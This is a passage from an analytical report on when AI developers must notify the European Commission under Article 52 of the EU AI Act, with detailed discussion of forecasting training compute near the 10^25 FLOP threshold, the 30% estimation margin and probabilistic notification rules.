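Notifying early also puts a provider at a disadvantage because the Commission asks whether a model is among the most advanced *at the time of notification*. Suppose the best models now score 70% on some test, and the planned model should reach 72% in six months, when the best will probably score 85%. The planned model looks advanced compared with today's models, but it will be well behind on release. The provider should therefore include a forecast for competitors' models too, although the guidelines don't commit the Commission to giving it any weight.

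The provider bears the burden of proof and must present arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. Uncertainty therefore counts against the provider. If its forecast ranges from well below the best models to level with them, it has shown only that the model might lack those capabilities, which probably isn't enough.

In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, the people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter ask the Commission for a "rapid and reliable mechanism" to contest the presumption, among other remedies. They explain that they wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

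Under the guidelines, the European Commission sends the provider a draft decision before rejecting an argument, hears its response and gives it access to the file. The final decision includes reasons. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision, and making an argument doesn't suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. In the example of the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP plan, the Commission would have to answer within about six weeks of the notice to spare the developer any period under the safety duties. Still, notifying early has a real advantage, because the developer may get an answer before crossing the threshold.

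### Why planned safeguards don't count

A provider can also concede that its model will have high-impact capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. The Commission does not allow this argument to rest on safeguards, whether planned or already in place, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. It considers safeguards a way to reduce risks that the model still poses.

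This makes sense because if a provider could avoid classification by promising safeguards, it would also avoid the duty to keep testing whether they work. Once the model is classified, the provider can still count the safeguards towards its duty to mitigate risk.

The Act refers to a model's "specific characteristics", but the Commission gives no example of one that would make a highly capable model free of systemic risk. This leaves the provider with little basis for such an argument, so most serious challenges will have to rest on the model's capabilities.

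### When the facts change after a decision

When the European Commission accepts a provider's argument before training, the argument rests on a plan and a forecast, and either may turn out differently. Each acceptance therefore requires the provider to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, if it becomes known that they will, or if the provider learns that the original information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision, in which case the model becomes one with systemic risk.

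The phrase "it becomes known that there will be" repeats the forecast trigger in Article 52(1), so a change of plan can be enough to require a second notice. If a developer won acceptance for a model with light post-training and later decides to triple that post-training, it should notify again before doing the extra training. The guidelines set no two-week limit for this second notice, though the acceptance decision could set one.

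The case is less clear when a forecast made in good faith proves wrong. Suppose the developer predicted a score of 60% and the finished model reaches 80%. The developer accurately reported what it believed, so calling the prediction "incorrect information" seems harsh. But if the Commission relied on the model being weak and it is strong, a fact behind the decision has changed substantially. Either way, the developer should expect to notify again. Even after acceptance, the Commission can still designate the model later on its wider criteria.

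The Act provides less well for the opposite error, in which a provider loses its argument before training and then finds that the finished model is mediocre. Article 52(5) lets providers ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for models that the Commission designated under Article 52(4), not for those covered by the compute presumption. The Commission has said that it may consider new information after a notification, but the provider has no right to a new decision.

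### What the notice means for the Code and the public list

Signatories of the Code prepare two main safety documents: a Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report on each model. The Model Report is due before the model reaches the market, as Zacherl's copy shows. Sending an early notice doesn't bring that deadline forward, and the signatory can refer to the notice in the report instead of repeating it.

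The Framework matters sooner, because it must take account of models that a signatory is still developing and include estimates of when the signatory foresees reaching new levels of risk. Measure 1.1 of the Code sets the date by which a provider about to send its first notice must have the Framework in place.

Under the Code's safety chapter, information that signatories submit about future developments "will be understood as subject to change". The Act itself requires the notice under Article 52(1), so a provider can't assume that the same understanding applies there, and would do well to label its forecasts as forecasts.

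Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date. No official list seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Commission's page for Article 52 doesn't link to one, and its press release on the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), doesn't mention one. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the news site heise, reports that in September the Commission wouldn't say which model versions were available in the EU.

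The AI Office must have a working list, since Mätzler reports that its August requests for information included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act sets no date for publishing a version of the list and protects trade secrets. A model that has only been forecast to cross the threshold wouldn't belong on the list, because it is for models that already carry the classification.

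## How accurately can developers forecast training compute?

A developer that has settled a model's size and the amount of training data can forecast pre-training compute closely, because the calculation is mostly a matter of multiplying those two numbers. Larger errors come from later decisions, such as training for longer or repeating a stage that went wrong, and from post-training, where nobody knows in advance how much work will be worth doing. There is little public evidence on forecast accuracy, since few developers publish both a plan and a final figure, and most of the runs documented in detail used well below 10^25 FLOP.

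### Estimates from the model's design

The formula 6 × P × D estimates training compute from the number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D), both of which the developer chooses. Slow or faulty chips make the run take longer, but they don't change how many operations each token needs. Forecast errors therefore come mainly from changes of plan. If the developer trains on 10% more tokens than it intended, it uses 10% more compute.

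Developers can also use the wrong P for a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin, a project that trains language models in public, finished pre-training the model on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses 23 billion per token. The formula gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold, if P is 23 billion, and 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the threshold, if P is 535 billion. In its April 2025 working paper, the AI Office told providers to use the active parameters. The final guidelines instead limit the formula to dense models and offer a more general method, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass.

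Even for dense models, the formula omits attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with earlier ones. The compute this takes grows with the length of text the model handles at once. If the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model has dimensions typical for its size (80 layers, an internal width of 8,192 and training passages of 8,192 tokens), attention adds about 8% to pre-training compute, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The forecast total was only 4 × 10^23 FLOP below the threshold, so counting attention would put the model over it.

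The European Commission tries to account for attention in a footnote, which limits the short formula to models whose number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the text length in tokens. Any modern language model easily meets this condition. The footnote appears to be a mistake, because the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites for the formula compares text length with the model's *width*. Developers can calculate the compute used for attention before training, so it needn't cause a forecast error, but a developer near the threshold shouldn't rely on the short formula.

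### Estimates from the hardware

A forecast based on the formula N × L × H × U can go wrong in more ways, because the developer has to predict how long the chips will run and how efficiently. The hypothetical developer expects to run its 8,192 chips for 30 days at 40% utilisation. The table shows the effect of actual utilisation being five percentage points higher or lower.

| Utilisation | Pre-training compute in 30 days (FLOP) | Total with planned post-training (FLOP) | Days needed for the planned 20 trillion tokens |
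|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7.35 × 10^24 | 8.55 × 10^24 | 34 |
| 40% | 8.4 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 30 |
| 45% | 9.45 × 10^24 | 10.65 × 10^24 | 27 |

At 45% utilisation, the model crosses the threshold only if the developer trains for the full 30 days. If training stops at 20 trillion tokens, the total is 9.6 × 10^24 in every row, and utilisation changes only the end date. An error in forecast utilisation therefore causes an error in forecast compute when the developer plans to train for a fixed time.

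Utilisation also affects the plan, because developers choose a model that fits the chip time they have. Marin had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips from 15 July 2026 and wanted the best model it could get by December. Dial recounts that the team asked every week whether launching at once or spending another week on utilisation would produce a better model. It also had to guess how much it could improve utilisation during the run. Until a team settles such questions, its forecast of total compute can be no more accurate than its forecast of how fast the chips will run.

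That speed can be hard to predict on new hardware. NVIDIA reports 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip for training the model DeepSeek-V3 on its GB300 system, compared with 606 in earlier results on the GB200. These are a vendor's showcase figures from a test on 256 chips, and they don't show how much of the gain came from better chips and how much from better software. But a developer that booked the newer chips and assumed the older speed would have underestimated the speed by a factor of 2.7.

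Developers also measure utilisation in different ways. To save memory, many discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The European Commission lets providers leave out the repeated work. A developer whose measurement tool counts that work might use a utilisation of 53% when it needs 40%. For the hypothetical model, that mistake would raise the pre-training estimate from 8.4 × 10^24 to 11.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

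Number formats cause a similar problem. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the peak speed in the formula has to be for the same format used to calculate the utilisation figure. The AI Office's April paper asked providers that used several formats to average their peak speeds. The July guidelines mention averaging only across chip types, but they still count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

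Hardware-based estimates of training compute depend on the assumed utilisation. In its April paper, the Commission assumed 56% utilisation and estimated 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP for an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours. In the July guidelines, it changed only the assumed utilisation, to 50%, and the estimate fell to 10^23 FLOP. Hardware-based and design-based estimates agree better when someone has measured utilisation. For a small language model with a published utilisation of 56%, the AI Office calculated 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP from the hardware and 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP from the design.

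Training runs also lose time to interruptions. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, still one of the most detailed accounts, lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. Of these, 419 were unplanned, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta still spent more than 90% of the period on effective training, with utilisation of 38% to 43%. In 2026 Microsoft AI reported 90% productive time for a pre-training run on about 8,000 chips.

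If the hypothetical developer measured its 40% utilization only while the chips were working and forgot that a tenth of the time would be lost, it would perform 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days instead of 8.4 × 10^24. It would probably run for another three days to make up the difference. After a fault, a run also restarts from its last saved copy and repeats the steps since then. The cluster therefore performs more operations than the token count implies, and the Commission's examples of what to leave out don't include repeated steps.

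### Planned and actual compute in documented runs

Marin 535B-A23B is the clearest recent case of a developer publishing a training plan and then carrying it out. In early September, about two weeks into the run, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that it would take about three months and cover 18 trillion tokens. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), an announcement by Open Athena, the non-profit behind Marin, gave 1 December as the end date for pre-training. Pre-training finished 26 days before that date, on exactly the planned number of tokens.

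The error in planned pre-training compute was therefore close to zero, although the public end date was off by nearly four weeks. Multiplying the cluster's actual average speed by the announced duration would have overestimated the compute by roughly a third. The team's internal schedule was more accurate than its public one. According to Dial, it allowed about 80 days for training plus 15 days of buffer, and the run took about 11 weeks. Some hardware failed during the run, but according to Hall the system recovered automatically. The team also changed the data mix, the way chips exchanged data and the length of the training passages mid-run, but kept the total number of tokens the same.

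Marin had used spare time differently on its first model, which has 8 billion parameters. It followed what it calls the "Tootsie Roll" process, in which a team starts training before it knows the best recipe and makes changes as it learns. Marin explains in its retrospective that the run grew from 4.78 trillion tokens to 12.75 trillion, initially because there was time left. A forecast based on the smaller number would have been too low by a factor of 2.7. The team kept training because it had chips and a model that could still improve, not because it had miscalculated.

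Marin began training its 32-billion-parameter model on four groups of Google's TPU chips that Google could reclaim at any time. It dropped to three as spare capacity ran out, then moved to a reserved cluster of an older type. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes recovery from the lost chips as nearly automatic. Repeated jumps in the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, caused more trouble, and after 80,000 steps the team could no longer control them. Two attempted fixes failed, so the team changed the model's architecture and continued from the saved weights.

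The last stage, a "cooldown" on better data with smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, also went wrong, because test questions had leaked into the training data and the data was badly shuffled. The team discarded the cooldown and ran it again. The training that produced the final model used 6.44 trillion tokens, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The discarded cooldown and rescue attempts used another 1.09 trillion tokens, an extra 17%.

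Marin's retrospective gives no planned total to compare with these figures. The phase after the architecture change was set to end at step one billion, which must have been a placeholder, since the whole run ended at step 192,000. The team stopped that phase after one pass through its main dataset.

| Marin model | Published plan | Outcome | Pre-training compute in the final model (6 × P × D) |
|---|---|---|---|
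| 8B | Later phases not planned in advance | Grew from 4.78 to 12.75 trillion tokens | 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 32B | No total stated | 6.44 trillion tokens, plus 1.09 trillion discarded | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 535B-A23B | 18 trillion tokens by 1 December 2026 | 18 trillion tokens by 5 November 2026 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

Hugging Face also had to discard work on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The final model was trained on 11 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*. After the first trillion, the model was performing worse than expected, and the team traced this to a bug that gave several chips the same random seed instead of different ones. The team restarted from the beginning (*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note*, 2025), so the project used about 9% more pre-training compute than the final run alone. A faulty data loader had also slowed the chips,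 which would have made a forecast based on utilisation less accurate.

Restarts like these widen the gap between the two formulas. The Commission excludes compute that helps only through lessons people learn, which seems to cover a discarded cooldown, but the cluster's logs still record those operations. If the hypothetical developer lost 17% of its pre-training compute in the same way, its logs would show 11.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of the project, while the estimate based on the final model's training tokens would still be 9.6 × 10^24.

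A chip budget for the whole project is an even worse guide. Experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 took over 160,000 chip-hours, more than half as many as the final run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook. The Commission's count would exclude most of that work.

The runs here come from small teams that work in the open, and it is unclear how well they represent leading developers. A large company has more experience and more to lose from a failed run, so it probably plans more carefully. It also has more spare chips if it decides to train for longer than planned. Marin improved with practice, and its 2026 run went to plan after two earlier runs had changed partway through. But one such run doesn't establish an error rate, and the published record is too small to support a figure such as "developers are usually within 10%".

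### Why post-training is harder to forecast

Pre-training has a natural stopping point, the end of the planned data, but reinforcement learning often doesn't. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to each problem, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The team can repeat this for as long as scores rise.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes a reinforcement learning recipe that "sustains long, log-linear performance improvement". Log-linear means that each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. If doubling the compute adds three points to a test score, the next three points take another doubling. The curve is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show an obvious point at which to stop training. If the hypothetical developer chose to double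 its post-training compute once more, that compute would rise from 1.2 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and its total to 10.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

This can matter for real models near the threshold, such as Microsoft's. That model uses 35 billion parameters per token, and its base model trained on about 33.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives about 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP before any reinforcement learning. Later training and synthetic data would have to add nearly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 30% of the total, to reach 10^25. A forecast based on pre-training alone couldn't show whether the finished model would cross the threshold.

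Training compute also depends on the length of the answers, since generating each token and training on it both take compute. Models that learn to reason often write longer answers as they improve, as DeepSeek found with R1, so the later steps of reinforcement learning can take much more compute than the first ones. A developer that extrapolates from an early trial by assuming constant compute per step will underestimate the total.

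Synthetic data adds another uncertainty, because rejected samples usually count towards the total. Suppose the hypothetical developer needs 200 billion tokens of synthetic text and generates them with another dense model of 70 billion parameters. If it expects to keep a fifth of what it generates, it plans to generate a trillion tokens, which takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If it keeps only a twentieth, it must generate four trillion, which takes 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The extra 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP is just enough to take the model over the threshold, even though it trains on no more text than planned.

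The Commission excludes some post-training work. Providers needn't count compute for training reward models, which score a model's answers, or other auxiliary models. They also needn't count failed experiments in generating synthetic data if they discard the results. These exclusions lower the total, but they require a developer to forecast how much of its post-training cluster's activity will count, not just how busy the cluster will be.

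Some developers also start pre-training before they have much experience of the later stages. Dial writes that Marin intended its 535-billion-parameter model partly as a base for developing reinforcement learning, including the team's first large-scale runs. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) describes the open-source tools for this work as immature compared with those of leading labs, and says there is very little good public data for it. When Marin started the pre-training run, it had no comparable project of its own from which to estimate the compute that later stages would need. Leading developers are in a better position, but they revise their methods often enough that last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's.

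### Is pre-training still the "vast majority"?

In April 2025, the AI Office justified its proposal to forecast only pre-training compute by saying that pre-training was still the "vast majority" of the total for the most advanced models. Published figures support this for models from around the end of 2024, but less clearly for later ones.

DeepSeek has been unusually open about how its training compute is split between pre-training and post-training. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 gave 2.79 million chip-hours for all of training, of which post-training took about 5,000, or 0.2%. For R1, which it built on V3's base model, DeepSeek reported 147,000 chip-hours of further training in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, or about 5% of the combined hours. The estimate of about 20% that Erben and colleagues cite for R1 therefore looks too high, especially since chips tend to perform fewer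 operations per hour when generating text than in pre-training. For DeepSeek-V3.2, in December 2025, the company reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pre-training.

xAI went much further with Grok 4. At the launch in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. It gave no totals in FLOP, and a launch chart is weaker evidence than a technical report. If the chart was roughly right, the AI Office's assumption was out of date for at least one leading model within three months. Few other developers publish the split, so nobody outside the companies can say what is typical in 2026.

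Post-training compute is the least certain part of the forecast, and its growing share of the total makes the whole forecast less certain. The table shows how far the final total would exceed the forecast if post-training used twice as much compute as the developer planned.

| Planned share of post-training | Final total above forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 12.5% (the hypothetical model) | 12.5% |
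| 50% | 50% |

A large error in forecasting post-training compute would barely change the total if post-training's share were as small as DeepSeek-V3's, but the same proportional error would take a forecast of 7 × 10^24 FLOP past the threshold if compute were split evenly between pre-training and post-training. This supports the Commission's later decision to ask for the cumulative total.

### Forecasting compute is not forecasting capability

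Developers make some very precise forecasts before large training runs, but these usually concern how good the model will be. They extrapolate from smaller models with a fitted curve called a scaling law. Marin used one for Delphi, a family of models whose largest member has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a hosting company's copy of the model description, Marin predicted that model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the full run. Hall reports that a later Marin model with 129 billion parameters finished within 1% of its predicted loss.

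Scaling laws sometimes predict a model's performance impressively well, but this isn't evidence that developers can forecast compute to within 1%, because the laws take the amount of compute as given. If a developer doubles the training data halfway through, a scaling law may predict the new loss just as well, but the original compute forecast will be off by a factor of two.

A developer can know its compute exactly and still be unsure how the model will perform. Open Athena published a performance forecast for the 535-billion-parameter model based on runs 300 times smaller, and called the forecast a lower bound because the team would keep improving the model during the run. Benchmark scores are usually harder to predict than loss. For Delphi, Marin forecast them in two steps, combining its own compute curve with a relation observed across models.

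Under Article 52, a provider needs a compute forecast to decide whether to notify. It needs a capability forecast only if it wants to argue that the model won't be among the most advanced. The two forecasts can still influence each other. A team may add more data before the run starts if its scaling law predicts a disappointing model, or extend the run if the model falls short of the prediction.

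## How should a forecast close to the threshold be treated?

The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%, but the threshold has no such tolerance. A provider with an honest forecast slightly below 10^25 FLOP can therefore start training without notifying the Commission, but must notify it if the running total later passes 10^25. It is less clear how likely a crossing has to be before the provider should give advance notice.

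### What the 30% margin covers

In Annex A.2 of its guidelines, the European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as the result is accurate "in the providers' best judgement" to within 30% of the reported estimate. It explains that precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete. Providers still have to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

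The margin is 30% of the reported figure, so if a provider reports R, the true total may be anywhere from 0.7 × R to 1.3 × R. That range includes the 10^25 FLOP threshold when R is between 10^25 / 1.3 and 10^25 / 0.7, or about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Reported estimate (FLOP) | True total, if within 30% | Side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | Below |
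| 9.6 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25 | Either |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 | Either |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Above |

The 30% applies to the total, so a provider can badly misestimate a small part of the training and still stay within it. If the hypothetical developer's pre-training figure is exact, its post-training and synthetic data could take up to 3.4 times the planned compute without the total error exceeding 30%.

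The Commission's test depends on the provider's judgement of how accurate its estimate is, although Orrick summarises the final guidelines as requiring accuracy within a 30% margin. A provider that had good reason to expect an error below 30% may have met the test even if the error turned out to be 40%. A figure that turned out to be right would still fail if the provider had thought it could easily be off by half. The Commission doesn't specify how confident the provider has to be. Outsiders would also struggle to check the result because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

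In the April 2025 draft, the AI Office proposed a much smaller tolerance, under which an approximation would be presumed valid if it changed the final result by less than 5%. This covered shortcuts in the arithmetic, such as leaving out attention, but not uncertainty about how much training the provider would do. For synthetic data, the draft separately allowed "reasonable estimates" where precise information was impractical to obtain.

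The 5% figure was hard to apply even to shortcuts. Erben and colleagues compared two counts for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model from 2024. The short formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The AI Office's own recommended formula would therefore have fallen just outside the office's presumption for this model. A provider would also have needed the detailed count to show that the shortcut changed the result by less than 5%, and could then have used that count instead.

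Commenters wanted more leeway in estimating training compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, pointed out that there is no standard method for measuring it. The submission asked the AI Office to accept "robust estimation methods", with companies ready to explain their calculations. Erben and colleagues also suggested allowing a margin of error.

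The Commission doesn't explain why it chose 30%, but the margin is not especially loose given how far the two standard methods can disagree. Erben and colleagues report a 1.4-fold difference across 23 pairs of hardware-based and design-based estimates. If two estimates differed by that much and a provider reported the lower one when the higher was correct, the error would be 40% of the reported figure. But providers have better records than the outsiders who compile such comparisons, so their two estimates should usually be closer.

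### Does the margin excuse a forecast that proves too low?

Suppose the developer estimates that its run will take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, starts without notifying the Commission, and ends up using 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 8% above the estimate, well within the margin. If the estimate was honest, the developer seems to have done nothing wrong by starting without notice.

The 30% margin sets how accurate the estimate must be, but a developer must still notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. Article 51(2) applies to any total greater than 10^25, and the Commission can't add a tolerance to the Act through non-binding guidelines. It doesn't try to, since it tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute.

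A small forecasting error can still take away most of the Commission's advance warning. If post-training runs at the same speed as pre-training, the developer crosses the threshold on day 36 and finishes on day 37. Its notice could be due as late as day 50, almost two weeks after training ends. If the developer had forecast accurately before the run, the notice would have been due by day 14.

It is less clear what happens if the provider never finds out that it crossed the threshold. The Commission gives estimates made before the end of training as only one example of why a margin is needed, so the margin seems to apply to final totals too. The hypothetical developer might finish exactly on plan and record only the short formula's total of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when a count that included attention would give 1.02 × 10^25 and put the model over the threshold.

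A fine would be hard to justify in that case. The developer followed the Commission's guidelines, and Article 101 of the Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. But the model would still be over the threshold, and the developer would have to notify once it learned of the more accurate count.

The answer should be different if the developer had made both counts before the run and relied on the lower one. Read literally, the guidelines seem to permit this, because they allow any method and 9.6 × 10^24 is within 30% of 1.02 × 10^25. But a developer with a settled plan, and a more complete calculation that puts it over the threshold, has good reason to know that the model will cross. Article 52(1) requires notice based on that knowledge, whichever figure the developer prefers. The 30% margin makes more sense as an allowance for errors that a developer can't readily remove.

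Erben and colleagues would limit this kind of choice by having providers use both standard methods and take the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower figure. The choice of average can decide whether the combined estimate crosses the threshold. If one method gives 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24, below the threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, above it. When the estimates differ this much, the provider would do better to find out which one is wrong.

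### Three rules for deciding when to notify

The simplest rule is to notify if the central estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. This is in effect what the European Commission instructs providers to do, and it is easy to apply and to check afterwards. But a model forecast to land just below the threshold has nearly an even chance of crossing it. The rule also gives a provider that would rather not notify a reason to lower its estimate by a few per cent.

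A more cautious provider could notify if the upper bound of its range is above the threshold. With a 30% margin, that means notifying for any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24. The hypothetical developer would notify, since its upper bound is 1.25 × 10^25. The Commission would rarely be surprised when a model crosses the threshold, but it would receive many notices about models that never do. And if providers could set their own margins, they could avoid notifying by claiming to be more certain than they are.

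The third option is to notify if the probability of crossing is above a set level. One way to calculate that probability is to assume that the final total follows a lognormal distribution around the forecast, so that errors are proportional to the size of the run:

P = Φ(ln(m/T)/σ)

Here m is the median forecast, so the final total is equally likely to be above or below it, and T is the threshold. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the error on a logarithmic scale, so a σ of 0.15 means a typical error of roughly 15%. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. For the hypothetical model, m/T is 0.96 and its natural logarithm is −0.041. Dividing by 0.15 gives −0.27, and Φ(−0.27) is about 39%.

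| Median forecast (FLOP) | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 × 10^24 | under 0.1% | 7% | 23% |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.6 × 10^24 | 21% | 39% | 45% |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | over 99.9% | 89% | 73% |

All three values of σ are assumptions, because there is too little public data to estimate it. The middle value roughly describes a provider that is 95% confident of being within the Commission's 30% margin. In the table, the chance of crossing the threshold with a forecast of 9.0 × 10^24 ranges from 2% to 36%, depending on σ.

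The rules differ mainly in how probable a crossing has to be before the provider must notify. With σ at 0.15, the formula puts that probability at 50% for the central-estimate rule and about 4% for the upper-bound rule. If a provider had to notify only when even the lower end of its range was above the threshold, the probability would be about 99%, which is close to the strict reading of "known".

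A bell curve suits small errors in carrying out a fixed plan, but it describes the largest forecast errors poorly, because those come from developers changing their plans. One of Marin's runs grew to 2.7 times its early length, and with σ at 0.15 the formula gives an overshoot of that size almost no probability. A developer near the threshold can also decide to stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so whether it crosses is partly its own choice.

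A more realistic forecast would consider each plausible plan separately. Suppose the hypothetical developer thinks there is an 80% chance that it keeps to its plan and a 20% chance that it doubles its post-training, which would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^25. With σ at 0.05 for either plan, the chance of crossing is 21% under the first and 94% under the second. The overall chance is 0.8 × 21% + 0.2 × 94%, or about 35%, and more than half of it comes from the possible change of plan. The 80% and 20% are also guesses, but people who know the project can at least argue about whether they are reasonable.

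The right probability at which to notify depends on how harmful each mistake is. If a needless notice does harm c and a late one does harm L, notifying is worthwhile when the probability of crossing the threshold is above c / (c + L). If a late notice is four times as harmful as a needless one, the level is 20%. A provider using that level, with σ at 0.15, would notify for forecasts of 9.0 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24, but not for 8.0 × 10^24.

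There is a decent case for setting the probability that triggers a notice well below 50%. A notice can be short, and it doesn't bring the safety duties forward. But the provider has to disclose an unreleased product to a regulator and may face questions, and the AI Office would have to sort through notices about models that never cross the threshold.

The Act's "will be met" would be hard to reconcile with a 20% rule, though the Commission's looser "reasonably likely" leaves more room for one. Erben and colleagues had asked for clear standards on what counts as "reasonable certainty" that a model will cross the threshold, but the guidelines don't provide them. For now, the central-estimate rule seems the best fit, as long as the provider makes the estimate honestly and keeps updating it.

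A provider whose forecast is just below the threshold can also discuss it informally with the AI Office. In its April paper, the AI Office said it expected "close informal cooperation" with providers during training. This would give the Office some warning without requiring the provider to declare that its model will cross the threshold.

Whichever rule it uses, a provider near the threshold should write down its estimate before the run. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says the AI Office's first requests for information show that it expects providers to have already checked the criteria for systemic risk. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers give planned minimum and maximum training durations along with their estimate. This would show the range of the forecast, which a single figure does not.

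### Which developers does this affect?

The largest developers can usually ignore forecast error when deciding whether to notify about their main models. xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips by July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day and passes the 10^25 threshold in about three days. A 90-day run would total about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If a developer forecast that total and had overestimated thirtyfold, the model would still cross the threshold. A 30% error would move the crossing by about a day. But the same companies train smaller models, and some may end up close to the threshold.

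The 30% margin makes the outcome uncertain for projects that use between about 5.4 million and 10 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly 3,800 to 7,000 chips for two months. At the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim assumed, the compute would cost between about $10 million and $18 million. A well-funded start-up or a national research programme could afford that, but may have fewer lawyers and less experience of forecasting large runs than the leading companies.

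Established companies train models of this size too. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 used about 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, and would enter the uncertain range if later stages added only a tenth more. More developers could be affected as training at this scale becomes routine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and projected 165 by the end of 2028.

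Some developers may also aim for a total just below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capabilities without crossing the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or have the model do more computation when it answers. A developer that deliberately plans for 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP needs an unusually accurate forecast to stay below the threshold.

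A developer whose forecast is just below the threshold also has a reason to skip useful training. *Key concerns* warns that companies that modify other people's models might avoid minor safety modifications to keep a model under the threshold. The developer could be tempted to do the same with its own model.

Forecasting is harder for companies that modify a model trained by another company. To tell whether they have used more than a third of the original model's training compute, they have to estimate both their own compute and the original developer's. If each estimate is within 30% of the true figure, the true ratio could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the estimated one. A modification estimated at between 18% and 62% of the original's compute could therefore be above or below one third.

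Few companies are likely to have a forecast close to the threshold soon. In April 2025 the AI Office assumed that few or no modifications yet used even 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

*Key concerns* describes a likelier case, in which a small company fine-tunes a model just below 10^25 FLOP. Under the April draft, the company would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the combined compute passed the threshold and the company knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original model's compute. The Commission left this scenario out of its July list of events that trigger notification, but its annex still counts the compute behind any existing weights that a provider builds into a model. A small company that starts from a model at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore can't be sure that it has nothing to report.

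## What happens when the training plan changes mid-run?

In its guidelines, the European Commission tells a provider whose forecast is below 10^25 FLOP to "closely monitor" its actual and expected compute during training and throughout the model's lifecycle, so that it knows "if and when" the total has met or will meet that threshold. A new plan can therefore start the two-week notification period even if the forecast was right for the original plan.

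Only a revision that takes the expected total past the threshold starts a notification period. If a developer raises its forecast from 9.6 × 10^24 to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, it still has nothing to report. If it has already notified the Commission of a total above the threshold and then plans a larger one, no new period starts, although the reported figure is out of date.

### How binding is the duty to monitor?

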